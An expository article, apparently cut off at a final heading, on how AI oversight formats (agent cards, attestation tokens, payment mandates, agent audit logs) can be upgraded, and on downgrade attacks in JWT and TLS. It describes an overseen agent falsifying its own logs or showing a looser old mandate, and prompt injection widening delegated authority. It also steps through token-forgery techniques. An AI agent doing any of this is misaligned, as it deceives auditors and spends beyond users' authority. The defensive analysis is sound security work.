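# Upgradability and ossification in AI oversight protocols

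## What oversight formats are and why they have to change

An oversight format is an agreed structure for a message or record used to check what an AI agent is, what it may do, or what it has done. An AI agent here means a program built around a language model that acts for a person or an organisation by calling tools, buying goods, editing files and passing work to other agents. The people responsible for an agent rarely watch it act, so they or their software rely on signed evidence.

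The formats described below all date from 2025 or 2026, and some have already changed. Upgradability is how easily a format's users can move to a new version and abandon the old one. A format has ossified when it can no longer change because deployed software fails on anything new. Few researchers have studied upgradability or ossification for AI agents. Most of what engineers know about them comes from web encryption and login tokens, which have both been through several forced upgrades.

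### Hashes, signatures and tokens

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The common hash function SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 256 bits, and changing one character of the input gives a completely different result. A hash function is useful for security only as long as nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one. A shared-key authentication code also lets a recipient check a message, but it uses a single secret key that both sides hold. It is fast and simple, but everyone who can check such a code can also produce one, so it cannot prove to an outsider which side wrote the message. That is a serious limitation for evidence that an auditor or a court may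 read later.

A token is a compact message that carries claims, which are statements about a subject, and a signature or authentication code. The most common kind is the JSON Web Token (JWT), whose claims are name-value pairs in JSON, a text format. The issuer is the party that signs the token.

A valid signature shows only that a message was signed with a particular key and that nobody has altered it since, not that the message is true.

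### Four kinds of evidence

Other agents read an agent's identity card before dealing with the agent. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes the Agent Card of A2A, a protocol for communication between agents that Google published in April 2025. The card lists an agent's capabilities and login requirements, which other agents use to decide whether and how to hand over a task. A card for a weather agent might give the agent's name, one skill (forecasts), and a web address for requests. According to Google Cloud's reference pages, each address on the card must come with the protocol version used there, such as "0.3" or "1.0".

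The agent's operator produces the card and the client's software checks it. JSON allows the same content to be written in many ways, so the software first puts the card into a standard form, with its keys in a fixed order and unnecessary whitespace removed. It then verifies the signature over that form, as a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation explains. But *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) points out that signing is optional in A2A, so a client may find no signature to verify.

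Attestation is signed evidence about the state of a system, such as which model and software it is running. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam et al., 2025) defines the standard token for it. The paper's simplest example has five claims: a random value that proves the token is fresh, a serial number, a number identifying the manufacturer, the software name "Acme IoT OS" and the software version 3.1.4. The system under examination, called the attester, produces the evidence. A verifier checks it, and a relying party acts on the result, perhaps by admitting the device to a network or by allowing payments up to a limit.

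The format was designed with phones, routers and small connected devices in mind, but AI hardware now uses it too. NVIDIA's attestation service returns one overall token for a request and a separate token for each graphics processor. A draft profile filed with the IETF, the body that sets most internet standards, covers a processor, a virtual machine and its graphics processors in one result.

The third kind of evidence is a user's signed authorisation, known as a mandate in AP2, a protocol for purchases by agents. In an example from AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the agent drafts a mandate for one pair of "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold" from Demo Merchant. The user approves the draft on a trusted surface, a screen run by ordinary code with no language model in it. The approved mandate names the agent's public key and expires after one hour. When the agent finds the shoes, it signs a second,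 specific mandate with its own key and presents both.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the merchant to verify that the agent may buy the goods, and the user's credential provider (such as a digital wallet) to verify that the agent may pay for them. Each then accepts or refuses. The term "user-signed" can mean that the company behind the agent signed with its own key after the user consented, in which case the merchant is trusting the company.

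An audit record lets people review an agent's actions afterwards. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a working draft, proposes a format that holds a session's messages, tool calls, tool results, visible reasoning and system events in order. A record might show a request to summarise a file, a call that read the file, and then a call that changed a production server. A recording tool produces the record and a key holder signs it. The agent's operator, an auditor or a public authority checks it and decides whether the agent stayed within its authority and, if not, what to do. By then the server has already changed. The draft presents such records mainly as a means of detection.

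### Version numbers, algorithm identifiers and extensions

The same draft contains the three devices by which designers let a format change, and they are easy to confuse.

Every record starts with a version number, such as "3.0.0-draft", which the reading software uses to select its parser and validation rules. A new version can change anything, including which fields are compulsory, what they mean and how they fit together. The signature's header has a field for an algorithm identifier, which names the algorithm protecting the message, so an issuer can switch to another signature algorithm without changing the rest of the record. Almost every structure in the session trace also allows additional named fields, optional extensions that a vendor can add without anyone else's agreement.

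That freedom means software needs a rule for handling extensions it does not recognise. Lundblade and colleagues advise readers of attestation tokens to ignore unknown claims. AP2 instead requires an unknown constraint in a mandate to be treated as failed. Both rules make sense, because a verifier that skips an unfamiliar software label loses some information, while a merchant who skips an unfamiliar spending limit lets the agent overspend.

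### Why the formats have to change

Attacks on hash functions improve over time. Researchers published colliding inputs for MD5 in 2004 and for its successor SHA-1 in 2017, years after engineers had built both into certificates and signed documents. Agent cards and mandates rely on SHA-256, which has no comparable weakness today, but nobody can promise that this will remain true for the lifetime of an archive.

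Replacing a signature algorithm can also weaken protections unrelated to forgery. In AP2, the payment side receives only a hash of the shopping basket, to keep the contents private. Someone could still try to identify the contents by hashing many likely baskets and comparing the results. AP2 defends against this with randomness in the merchant's signature, which is part of the hashed text. Ed25519, a respected signature scheme, is deterministic and adds no randomness. The main specification therefore rules out deterministic schemes for this purpose, although AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* would allow one if the basket itself contains a random value. An engineer who switched to a deterministic scheme by changing only the algorithm identifier could expose the basket's contents even though every signature still verified.

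Some checks stop providing protection even though their mathematics is still sound. Card payments have long depended on a human who looks at a trusted page and presses a button. When it announced a working group on agent authentication, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for login standards, observed that existing authorisation models "were designed for direct human interaction". Once an agent can press the button, pressing it is only weak evidence of what the user wanted.

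The second reason formats have to change is that agents gain abilities that an old format has no field for. For example, the first version of AP2, 0.1, supported purchases with the user present. It sketched an "Intent Mandate" for absent users, which could include the agent's understanding of the request in natural language, but its roadmap left support for such purchases to versions numbered 1.x. That support arrived earlier, in version 0.2, as the FIDO Alliance reported when Google donated the protocol to it. Version 0.2 also reorganised the evidence, so that a user now signs typed constraints, which ordinary code can compare with the final basket.

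Delegation is further behind. Version 0.2 leaves the passing of a mandate from one shopping agent to another outside its scope. Zheng and Zhang state the missing rule as a condition on sets: whatever agent A delegates to agent B must be a subset of what A itself was allowed to do,

delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A].

They found no protocol that enforces it. A2A has no way to express the limit, so software cannot check it until a future version or extension adds one. However, the condition is their own proposal, and A2A's designers never promised to meet it.

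Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that governance frameworks for agents start to go out of date before practitioners adopt them. They present this as a judgement and do not measure it. AP2's early change of plan is consistent with their claim, but one protocol is weak evidence of how quickly frameworks generally go out of date.

### The dilemma of the old version

Suppose version 1 of a mandate uses a signature algorithm whose signatures an attacker can now forge, and version 2 uses a sound one. A merchant who accepts both is only as safe as version 1, because the attacker will send version 1. A merchant who accepts only version 2 is safe from that forgery but turns away every honest customer whose agent has not upgraded.

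In symbols, let *s(v)* be the effort needed to defeat version *v*, and let *A* be the set of versions that a verifier accepts. Against an attacker who can choose freely, the verifier's strength is

S(A) = min *s(v)*, taken over every *v* in *A*.

Accepting a stronger version doesn't make a verifier more secure until it also stops accepting the weakest one. If a verifier still accepts version 1 from everyone, it gains no security when a standards body publishes an excellent version 2, even if most issuers adopt it. Each verifier decides when to stop accepting version 1 by setting its minimum accepted version, the oldest version it will accept.

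Clear labels help with only part of this. Each AP2 mandate has a type name that ends in a version number, such as "mandate.payment.1", and software must match the whole name exactly, so nobody can mistake an old mandate for a new one. The merchant still has to choose which names to keep on the list.

An attacker can't always choose the version freely. If version 1 has a broken algorithm, he can forge as many version 1 messages as he likes. If it lacks a field, such as a limit on delegation, he needs a genuine version 1 mandate, either one he kept or one from an issuer that still makes them. Short expiry times limit how long he can use it. AP2 recommends that a mandate for an absent user last no longer than the task requires. Short expiry times can't protect an audit record that must remain credible for years.

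Optional extensions pose the same choice on a smaller scale. A verifier that doesn't recognize a restriction can either ignore it, which makes it behave like the old version, or reject it, which shuts out whoever upgraded first.

### Who might exploit the choice

The classic adversary in protocol design is a network attacker, who can read, alter, replay and inject messages but holds none of the keys. Such an attacker might change an unsigned offer of versions so that two up-to-date parties settle on an old one, or replay someone else's authorisation. Signatures stop much of this, but only if they cover the part the attacker wants to change. In the audit format of Birkholz and colleagues, the signature covers the record's own version number but not a summary label in the header that also names the format.

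A compromised intermediary, such as a proxy, a gateway, or a bridge between two protocols, has a better position because the parties connect to it on purpose. If agents accept unsigned cards, the intermediary can strip the signature from a card and edit the rest. Zheng and Zhang modelled a bridge between A2A and MCP, a protocol that connects models to tools. In their model, hostile instructions in a tool's output pass through the bridge and expand the authority delegated on the other side. Analysing either protocol alone would not reveal this fault.

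Cryptography offers less protection against a dishonest issuer or operator, because they hold a legitimate key. An operator can sign a card that exaggerates an agent's skills, or edit a log before signing it, and the signature will still verify. An operator can also keep issuing an old format to avoid an awkward disclosure required by the new one, which looks much like a slow upgrade from outside.

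The overseen agent is the adversary with the least precedent in older protocols. AP2 assumes that preventing prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model reads) is infeasible, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker, even if its maker is honest. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an agent in control of its own recording can omit or falsify entries, so their format names the recording tool separately. Under AP2, the agent also drafts the mandate, stores it, and later selects which one to show the merchant. An agent that held a strict new mandate and a looser old one could present the looser one without forging anything.

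## Tokens that name their own verification method

An agent that shows a merchant the looser of two mandates can choose only among signed documents. Early software for JSON Web Tokens gave senders a wider choice, because they could also choose how the recipient verified a token. Signed agent cards and payment mandates use the same signature format or a closely related one, so their designers inherit both the weakness and a decade of fixes for it.

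### The three parts of a token

A signed JWT consists of a header, a payload and a signature. McLean (2015), in *Critical vulnerabilities in JSON Web Token libraries*, builds one with the header `{"alg":"HS256","typ":"JWT"}`. The "alg" field identifies the algorithm, and HS256 stands for HMAC-SHA256, a shared-key authentication code built on SHA-256. The payload is `{"loggedInAs":"admin","iat":1422779638}`, where "iat" means "issued at" and the number is a Unix timestamp for 1 February 2015.

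The issuer writes both parts in base64url, an encoding that uses only characters safe in a web address. Base64url hides nothing, so anyone who holds the token can read it or write an altered copy. The issuer then joins the two encoded parts with a period and computes the signature over the result:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(key, base64url(header) + "." + base64url(payload))

The encoded signature goes on the end after a second period. The IETF calls the result a JSON Web Signature (JWS), and a signed JWT is a JWS whose payload is a set of claims. The whole family of JSON signing and encryption standards is called JOSE.

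A straightforward verifier works in this order:

1. Split the token at its two periods and decode the first part to get the header.
2. Read the algorithm identifier, here "HS256".
3. Fetch the key.
4. Run that algorithm over the first two parts, exactly as they arrived, and test the result against the third.
5. If the test passes, decode the payload and check its claims, such as who issued the token and for whom.

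The verifier acts on the header in step 2 but does not authenticate it until step 4. If an attacker changes the algorithm identifier, the verifier runs whichever check the altered header names. The signature covers the header, so the change invalidates the original signature, but the attacker only has to replace it with a third part that passes the new check. As McLean put it, "we have to allow attackers to select which method we use".

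Such a library is only as strong as the weakest check it supports. A merchant who accepts several versions of a mandate is in a similar position, but the merchant decides which versions to accept. In these libraries, the library's author had decided which checks to implement, and the application's developer might never have seen the list.

The designers put "alg" in the header for a good reason. It supports cryptographic agility, the ability to replace one algorithm with another (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026, *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices*). The danger came from the range of permitted values, which include shared-key codes, public-key signatures, two kinds of encryption and no protection at all (Tervoort, *Three New Attacks Against JSON Web Tokens*). Changing one word in the header can therefore change what a successful check proves, as well as how hard it is to fake.

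### Three ways to forge a token

The simplest forgery uses an algorithm called "none", which means that the token has no signature. Its designers intended it for tokens whose integrity had already been verified by other means. McLean noted with some surprise that it was one of only two algorithms every JWT library had to implement, along with HS256. To exploit it, an attacker changes "HS256" to "none" in the header, edits the payload to claim any account, and leaves the signature empty. Faulty libraries accepted such a token as verified.

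It did so even when the application had supplied a secret key, as Spilman (2015) told a security mailing list in *Signature Bypass in several JSON Web Token Libraries (CVEs Needed?)*. An application that supplies a key expects a signature, so most library authors made "none" fail whenever the caller supplied a key. McLean thought this was a good idea but that it didn't fix the real problem, because the attacker could still choose among the other algorithms.

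The second forgery shows why that mattered. RS256 uses RSA, a kind of public-key signature. Most of the libraries McLean examined had a single function for every algorithm, verify(token, key). The key was the shared secret for HS256 and the issuer's public key for RS256. The function treated it as one or the other according to the token's header.

Suppose a server expects RS256 and passes its public key to this function. The attacker obtains the public key, writes whatever payload he wants and sets the header to "HS256". He computes an HMAC over his token, using the text of the public key as the secret. The server's library reads "HS256", treats the public key as a shared secret, repeats the calculation and gets a match. According to McLean, the only awkward part is that the attacker's copy of the key must be identical to the server's, down to the line breaks.

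Hiding the public key gives limited protection, because Tervoort published a script that computes an RSA public key from two tokens signed with RS256.

RS256 and HS256 are both sound, and an expert who reviewed them separately would have approved both. The forgery works because HS256 depends on the secrecy of its key, and in this attack that key is the RS256 public key, which anyone can see.

The third failure came from a fix in which some developers put "none" on a blocklist of forbidden algorithm names. Sheffer and colleagues describe software of this kind that ignored capitalisation when it read the header, contrary to the JOSE standards. An attacker wrote "noNE", which was not on the blocklist, and the software treated it as "none". The word can be capitalised in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and a blocklist that checks for one exact spelling misses the other 15.

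### How long the flaw lasted

McLean first wrote about the problem on 25 February 2015 and published the account of both attacks on 31 March. Spilman's notice, sent the same day, named six affected libraries. Four (namshi-jose, python-jwt, node-jsonwebtoken and pyjwt) had patches, and Spilman was unsure whether php-jwt and jsjwt did. Spilman had not seen any CVE identifiers, the public catalogue numbers that administrators use to track flaws.

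In May 2015, the IETF published the JWT and JWS standards with both "alg" and "none". But the accompanying algorithms standard, RFC 7518, forbade software from accepting unsigned tokens by default. In February 2020, the IETF added best practices in RFC 8725, which Sheffer and colleagues are now revising.

Developers kept making the mistake. *JOSE* (Madden, June 2026) is a draft standard that would deprecate "none". It cites a website that tracks public reports of software wrongly accepting "none", and counts 17 such reports. It also lists ten CVE identifiers with severity scores.

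| Year in the identifier | Flaws listed | Severity scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 2018 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 2020 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 2021 | 5 | 9.8, 9.1, 7.5, 7.5, 6.5 |
| 2022 | 1 | 7.6 |
| 2023 | 1 | 9.8 |

Three of the ten scores fall in the "critical" band. The list is partial, and Madden mentions many other flaws that never received an identifier, so its ending in 2023 does not mean the problem ended then. The counts are not evidence of a trend either. The version Madden filed in March 2026 gave 12 reports instead of 17, but it cited the website as of September 2023, and the extra five could have appeared at any time since then.

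One can call every case an implementation bug, since the standard barred developers from accepting unsigned tokens by default. Tervoort allows that reading for the newer attacks too, but argues that the bugs follow from understandable interpretations of the standards. Sheffer and colleagues blame under-specified mechanisms, incomplete implementations and careless use. The 2015 cases favour Tervoort's view. McLean found the same two flaws in many libraries and several programming languages, and when so many programmers make the same mistake, the design usually makes that mistake easy to make.

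### Other choices left to the sender

Tervoort looked for related attacks and found several. The closest exploits the fact that a JWT may be encrypted instead of signed. With public-key encryption, anyone can use the public key to create a valid message, but only the holder of the private key can read it. Some servers both issue and check tokens, so they give their library both keys. An attacker could encrypt a false token with the public key, and the library would decrypt it with the private key and treat successful decryption as proof that the token was genuine. The attack worked on three libraries (Authlib, JWCrypto and JWX) when the developer had not fixed the algorithm in advance.

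A header may also contain the public key itself, in a field called "jwk". A verifier that checks the signature with this key confirms only that the sender has the matching private key, and an attacker can easily make both keys. About five years before Tervoort's research, someone had found this flaw in a Cisco library. Tervoort found it again in part of Authlib.

In a third case, the sender controls how much computation the check requires. For tokens encrypted with a password, the header states how many times the recipient must apply a hash function to derive the key. Two libraries would accept Tervoort's figure of 2,147,483,647 rounds from an unknown sender, and could not detect that the token was invalid until they had completed them. Sheffer and colleagues now recommend rejecting anything above 1.2 million rounds, twice a common guideline of 600,000. Tervoort's figure is about 1,790 times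 that limit.

Controlling the algorithm doesn't stop every forgery. python-jwt, one of the libraries patched in 2015, had a list of allowed algorithms when Tervoort broke it years later. It passed each token to a second library for the signature check but read the claims with its own, cruder parser. Tervoort built a token that the two libraries parsed differently, so the signature check covered one set of claims and the application received another. The revised best practices have a separate rule for this, which is that verifiers should reject any supposed JWT that contains braces or quotation marks.

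### Why "none" existed and how the IETF is retiring it

Allowing "none" had some justification. OpenID Connect, a login standard built on JWTs, lets an application receive an unsigned token over TLS, the encryption used for web connections. TLS already prevents anyone from altering the token on the way, so a signature would be redundant. Sheffer and colleagues mention that "none" is also convenient where signing is optional, because the same code can process signed and unsigned content.

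Madden replies that such uses are few and have alternatives, and that the small risk of breaking some is worth taking to keep everyone else safe. The case for "none" looks even weaker for oversight evidence, because TLS protects a message only while it travels between two machines. A mandate passes from user to agent to merchant, and an auditor may open a log years after the connection closed, so the protection has to stay with the document. This argument is an inference from how TLS works and does not appear in Madden's draft.

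Even so, Madden's draft would have the official registry of JOSE algorithms list "none" as "Deprecated" rather than "Prohibited". Existing specifications and applications could keep using it, though they are encouraged to find alternatives. Application developers would have to disable it by default and could enable it only for the specific objects or operations that need it. New specifications built on JOSE could not allow it.

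That last rule would affect much of the current work on agents. In June 2026 the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* page listed 46 related documents outside the working group's own programme, and ten of them mentioned agents in their titles. Most such proposals never become standards, but any that build on JOSE would be subject to the rule.

Progress has been slow. Madden (2024) first raised deprecating old algorithms with the working group on 5 March 2024, nine years after McLean's disclosure. A year later, Madden (2025) dropped wording that asked library developers to commit to a removal timeline and described the remaining advice as an informal suggestion. The June 2026 draft restores a formal recommendation but still has no removal date. On 10 October 2026, the IETF's *Javascript Object Signing and Encryption (jose)* page showed a newer version, dated 25 September, waiting for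 an area director's go-ahead, so it was not yet an RFC. The 21 August version of the revised best practices was also still a draft.

Madden's draft would also tighten the requirements for new entries in the registry. Experts would approve a signature algorithm only if they reasonably believed it met existential unforgeability under a chosen message attack. This standard requires that an attacker who can obtain valid signatures on any messages he chooses still cannot produce a valid signature on a new one. "None" fails this standard, but HS256 and RS256 both meet it, so the rule would not have prevented the key swap, which arises only when one verifier supports both algorithms and lets the sender choose between them.

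### The repairs

Sheffer and colleagues first say that a library must let developers restrict the list of permitted algorithms and must never use anything outside it. They recommend an allowlist over a blocklist because nobody can predict every unsafe or misspelled name that an attacker might try. If the allowlist contains only RS256, the library rejects "none", "noNE" and "HS256" even if the developer has never heard of them. In the version that Sheffer, Hardt and Jones (2025) filed that November, libraries "SHOULD NOT" accept "none" unless explicitly asked to, which in IETF language allows exceptions. By August 2026 this had become "MUST NOT".

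An allowlist still fails if it contains both RS256 and HS256, as it might for an application with two kinds of customer. The next rule prevents this failure by tying each key to exactly one algorithm. The library looks up the key and refuses the token if its header names a different algorithm from the one recorded with the key. An RSA public key recorded for RS256 can then never serve as an HMAC secret. McLean proposed much the same in 2015, using an existing header field called "kid", which contains a key's identifier.

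A recipient must also decide which algorithms it accepts from each issuer. A merchant might take tokens from a bank that has moved from RS256 to a newer algorithm and from a small wallet company that still uses RS256. A single list for both would have to include RS256, so tokens signed with the bank's old key would still pass if that key were on file. With separate lists, the merchant can stop accepting RS256 from the bank immediately and keep accepting it from the wallet company until that company moves. The merchant must also confirm that the key belongs to the issuer named in the token. Otherwise the wallet company could sign tokens in the bank's name.

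Explicit types address a different confusion, in which a token issued for one purpose is accepted for another. The issuer puts a specific value in the header's "typ" field, such as "secevent+jwt" for a notice about a security event, and the verifier rejects tokens with any other value. An attacker can't relabel a genuine token, because the signature covers the header and the verifier has already fixed how to check the signature. The generic value "JWT", which the original standard suggested, doesn't help because every kind of token can carry it.

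Adding types to an existing format is harder. If updated verifiers require the new field, they reject every token from issuers who haven't upgraded. To avoid breaking anything, Sheffer and colleagues propose that verifiers reject a wrong "typ" value but allow the field to be missing. Old tokens without the field still get through, so the confusion remains possible until the verifier makes the field compulsory.

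The last repair is to use names that specify a single algorithm, because some older identifiers cover more than one. "EdDSA", for example, can mean a signature on either of two elliptic curves, depending on the key. A developer who puts "EdDSA" on an allowlist therefore allows both, perhaps unintentionally. RFC 9864, published by the IETF in October 2025, deprecates such names and defines fully specified ones such as "Ed25519". Sheffer and colleagues prefer the fully specified names for new systems, except where compatibility requires the older ones.

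Even a precise algorithm name leaves some details of signing unspecified. ECDSA, another common signature scheme, needs a fresh random value for each signature, and a poor random number generator can expose the private key. Sheffer and colleagues therefore recommend a variant that derives the value from the key and the message. Existing verifiers accept this variant without a new identifier, so the upgrade is unusually easy. But an AP2 merchant who followed this advice could expose the hidden shopping basket, and neither the algorithm identifier nor the signature check would show that the merchant had switched.

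### Changing algorithms without asking the sender

The "alg" field was meant to make algorithms replaceable, but it has been the target of many attacks. McLean proposed deprecating it, and PASETO, a rival token format, ties its algorithms to a version number. Sheffer and colleagues keep the field and still require applications to support cryptographic agility, because the set of safe algorithms changes as researchers find weaknesses and invent replacements. An application with RS256 hard-coded would be immune to the key swap, but it would have no replacement ready if somebody broke RS256.

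The two positions are close, since McLean objected only to letting the token's sender choose the algorithm and thought key identifiers could support a change of algorithm. A migration from RS256 to Ed25519 under the revised rules would go roughly like this. The issuer creates a new key and publishes it beside the old one. Each verifier records the new key together with its algorithm. The issuer starts signing with the new key, waits for the old tokens to expire, and withdraws the old key, after which verifiers delete their record of it. Until a verifier does so, it will still accept tokens from anyone who can forge RS256 signatures.

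The header continues to play a part in all this, as does the issuer's name in the payload, and both come from the sender. They are safe because they do no more than point to a row in a table that the verifier controls. If *T* is that table, the verifier accepts a token only when

- *T* has a row for the token's issuer and key identifier,
- the header's algorithm and type equal the ones in that row, and
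- the signature passes the row's algorithm with the row's key.

An attacker who points to a different row needs that row's signing key. The verifier should distrust even the pointer. Sheffer and colleagues warn that a hostile key identifier can inject commands into a database, and that a web address in the header can make a server fetch pages from its own private network.

A verifier must choose the check from its own configuration, never from the message. This rule applies both to a merchant reading a mandate and to an agent reading another agent's card. It also makes verifiers responsible for upgrading, because an issuer that adopts a better algorithm cannot rely on its new key until every verifier has updated its configuration.

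## Attacks on version and algorithm negotiation in TLS

A verifier can keep a table of keys and algorithms only for issuers it already knows. A web browser often connects to a server it has not contacted before, so the two must first settle on a protocol version and a set of algorithms, in an exchange called negotiation. Negotiation begins before the two sides share any secret, on a network where an attacker may be able to alter every message. In a downgrade attack, the attacker makes them settle on a weaker version or algorithm than they would otherwise have used.

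SSL 3.0 introduced a check against tampering with the negotiation, and its successor, TLS, kept it. In 2014 and 2015, researchers published three attacks that each got past the check in a different way.

### A simplified handshake

In TLS 1.0 to 1.2, the opening exchange, or handshake, goes like this once the optional messages are left out:

1. The client sends a ClientHello with the newest version it supports, a list of ciphersuites (named combinations of algorithms) and a fresh random value.
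2. The server answers with a ServerHello, which gives the version and the one ciphersuite it has chosen, along with its own random value.
3. The server sends a certificate containing its long-term public key. In some ciphersuites it also sends a temporary key, signed with the long-term one.
4. The client sends its part of the key exchange, and both sides compute the same master secret.
5. Each side sends a Finished message, and application data can then flow.

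The Finished message is a shared-key authentication code over the conversation so far:

Finished = MAC(master secret, hash(all earlier handshake messages))

Suppose a client offers one strong and one weak ciphersuite, and an attacker deletes the strong one in transit. The server receives only the weak one and chooses it. The first message now lists two ciphersuites in the client's copy of the conversation but only one in the server's. The hashes of the two copies therefore differ, the authentication codes don't match, and both sides end the connection. Authenticating the whole negotiation in this way is called transcript binding.

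The Finished messages check the negotiation at the end of the handshake, but they depend on a master secret established with the negotiated algorithms. If an attacker can steer the parties to a key exchange that he can break during the handshake, he can learn the master secret and forge the Finished messages.

### FREAK and the export keys

Until 2000, United States regulations limited the strength of cryptography that companies could export. SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 therefore included "export" ciphersuites with deliberately weak keys, limited to 512 bits for RSA. TLS 1.1 deprecated these ciphersuites and the main browsers stopped offering them, but many servers kept accepting them.

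In an ordinary RSA key exchange, the client picks a random secret and encrypts it with the public key in the server's certificate. In the export version, the server sends an extra signed message containing a temporary 512-bit key, and the client encrypts with that instead. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *A Messy State of the Union*, showed how an attacker could combine the two:

1. The client offers ordinary RSA. The attacker changes the offer to export RSA and passes it on.
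2. The server accepts export RSA. The attacker changes the reply back to ordinary RSA.
3. The server sends its signed 512-bit key, which the attacker forwards untouched.
4. The client should refuse this message, because ordinary RSA has no such step. Faulty clients accepted it and used the weak key in place of the strong one.
5. The attacker factors the weak key, decrypts the client's secret, computes the master secret and sends the client a valid Finished message.

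The client then accepted the connection as a secure one to the real server. Internet-wide scans suggested that more than 25% of HTTPS servers still supported export RSA, which Beurdouche and colleagues called surprisingly high. A colleague factored keys from prominent sites within hours on rented cloud machines. The attacker did not have to finish factoring the key during the handshake, because many servers reused the same temporary key, often for days, until they restarted.

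The underlying fault was in the clients. Each ciphersuite prescribes its own sequence of messages, and the standard leaves programmers to combine the sequences in one program. To add "Hello, C, D, Finished" to working code for "Hello, A, B, Finished", a programmer may let the program accept A or C and then B or D. The program will then also accept "Hello, A, D, Finished", a protocol that nobody designed or analysed. Beurdouche and colleagues tested eight TLS libraries by sending them messages out of order and found serious flaws of this kind in six. The export flaw affected most mobile browsers and a majority of desktop ones.

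### Logjam

Logjam, published two months after FREAK, needed no such bug. It attacked Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In this exchange, the server chooses a large prime *p*, a base *g* and a secret number *b*, and sends *p*, *g* and *g^b* mod *p*. The client sends back *g^a* mod *p* for its own secret *a*, and both can then compute *g^(ab)* mod *p*. With *p* = 23, *g* = 5 and *b* = 6, for example, the server sends 5⁶ mod 23 = 8 as its last value. Recovering 6 from 8, which is called computing a discrete logarithm, is easy with a prime this small but infeasible with a large one.

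As before, the attacker changes the client's offer to the export variety and relabels the server's answer. This time the server's message has the same structure in both varieties. The server signs *p*, *g*, *g^b* and the two random values, but not the name of the ciphersuite. A client that asked for ordinary Diffie-Hellman therefore receives a genuine signature on a 512-bit prime. It could detect the attack only from the prime's size, and most popular browsers accepted primes of 512 bits or more.

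Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, scanned the million most popular domains in March 2015. Of the 539,000 that offered HTTPS, 8.4% supported export Diffie-Hellman, and 92.3% of those used one of two primes. Most of the work in computing a discrete logarithm depends only on the prime, so an attacker could do that work in advance, once for each prime, and reuse it against most of these domains. The preparation took about a week for each prime, using thousands of processor cores for part of that time. After that, breaking a single connection took a median of 70 seconds.

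Seventy seconds is a long time for a browser to wait, but the attacker could keep Firefox waiting indefinitely by sending warning messages that reset its timer. Some browsers also had a feature called False Start, which sent the first encrypted request before the server's Finished message arrived. An attacker could record that request, which often contained a password or a login cookie, and decrypt it later. The Finished check would have failed eventually, but only after the browser had sent the data.

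FREAK exposed fewer secrets than Logjam for each hour of computing. Adrian and colleagues found that factoring a 512-bit RSA key took about three hours on 1,800 cloud cores, and the result worked only against servers using that key, while one week of preparation for Logjam worked against every server that shared the prime. An updated *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) puts Logjam's preparation time at about two days with newer hardware and software.

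Like the token identifier "EdDSA", the ciphersuite's name was not specific enough. It did not specify the prime, so a browser that allowed ordinary Diffie-Hellman also accepted almost any prime a server might send.

### POODLE and the browsers' retries

In POODLE, the Finished messages were correct and the attacker never had to forge one. TLS can safely settle on an older version. For example, the client offers TLS 1.2, the server answers with TLS 1.0, and the Finished messages cover both. But some servers failed when a client offered a version they didn't recognize, a fault called version intolerance, so browsers responded to failed connections by trying again with an older version, a practice called fallback. *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) calls this the "downgrade dance".

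A browser cannot tell a faulty server from an attacker who blocks its messages. If an attacker blocks every attempt that offers TLS, the browser retries with lower versions until it offers SSL 3.0. Each attempt is a new handshake with a new transcript, so the last handshake's Finished messages authenticate the browser's offer of SSL 3.0 and the server's acceptance, but do not cover the failed attempts.

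The attacker then exploits a flaw in SSL 3.0 itself. Its block ciphers encrypt data in chunks of, say, 16 bytes, and fill up the last chunk with padding. The final byte of the padding gives its length, the other padding bytes can be anything, and the authentication code covers none of them. The attack recovers a login cookie one byte at a time:

1. The attacker runs a script in the victim's browser, perhaps from a web page he controls, which makes the browser send requests to the target site. The browser adds the cookie to each one.
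2. He adjusts the length of each request so that the last block, *Cₙ*, is all padding and the unknown byte of the cookie comes last in an earlier block, *Cᵢ*.
3. He replaces *Cₙ* with a copy of *Cᵢ* and forwards the result.
4. The server decrypts the copy and usually rejects it. It accepts the request if the last decrypted byte happens to be 15, the correct value for a full block of padding, which happens once in 256 attempts on average.

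When the server accepts, the attacker can compute the cookie's byte as

*Pᵢ*[15] = 15 ⊕ *Cₙ₋₁*[15] ⊕ *Cᵢ₋₁*[15],

where ⊕ combines two bytes bit by bit and both *C* terms are encrypted bytes that he has already seen. A 20-byte cookie would take about 20 × 256 = 5,120 requests. No week of preparation or rented cloud machines are necessary.

Möller and colleagues gave no figure for the share of servers affected. According to Google's accompanying announcement, *This POODLE bites* (2014), nearly all browsers still supported SSL 3.0, which was then almost 18 years old.

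Fallback causes the same problem outside the web. IKE, which sets up keys for private networks, has no way to negotiate which of its two versions to use. A program tries version 2 and, if that fails, tries version 1, so an attacker only has to block the first attempt to force the use of version 1. MCP clients also have a fallback.

### A signal that the client is retrying

Möller and colleagues recommended a signal called TLS_FALLBACK_SCSV, which the IETF published as RFC 7507. When a client retries with an older version, it adds two bytes to its list of ciphersuites. An old server ignores them, as it would any ciphersuite it doesn't recognise. An updated server refuses the connection if it supports a newer version than the one the client offered.

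Suppose the client and server both support TLS 1.2 and an attacker blocks the first attempt. The client retries with TLS 1.1 and includes the fallback signal. The server supports 1.2, so it refuses the unnecessary retry. If the server's newest version is 1.1, the connection goes ahead. Clients should step down one version at a time, because a client that skips a version loses that version's better security and may be refused by a server whose newest version is the one skipped.

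The signal helps only if both the client and the server support it. It also relies on the older version's Finished check, since an attacker who can break that check can delete the signal and hide the change. The signal works against POODLE, which breaks SSL 3.0's encryption but not its handshake. It fails if the attacker can break the old version's key exchange before the handshake ends, as in Logjam.

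### Signatures over the whole transcript

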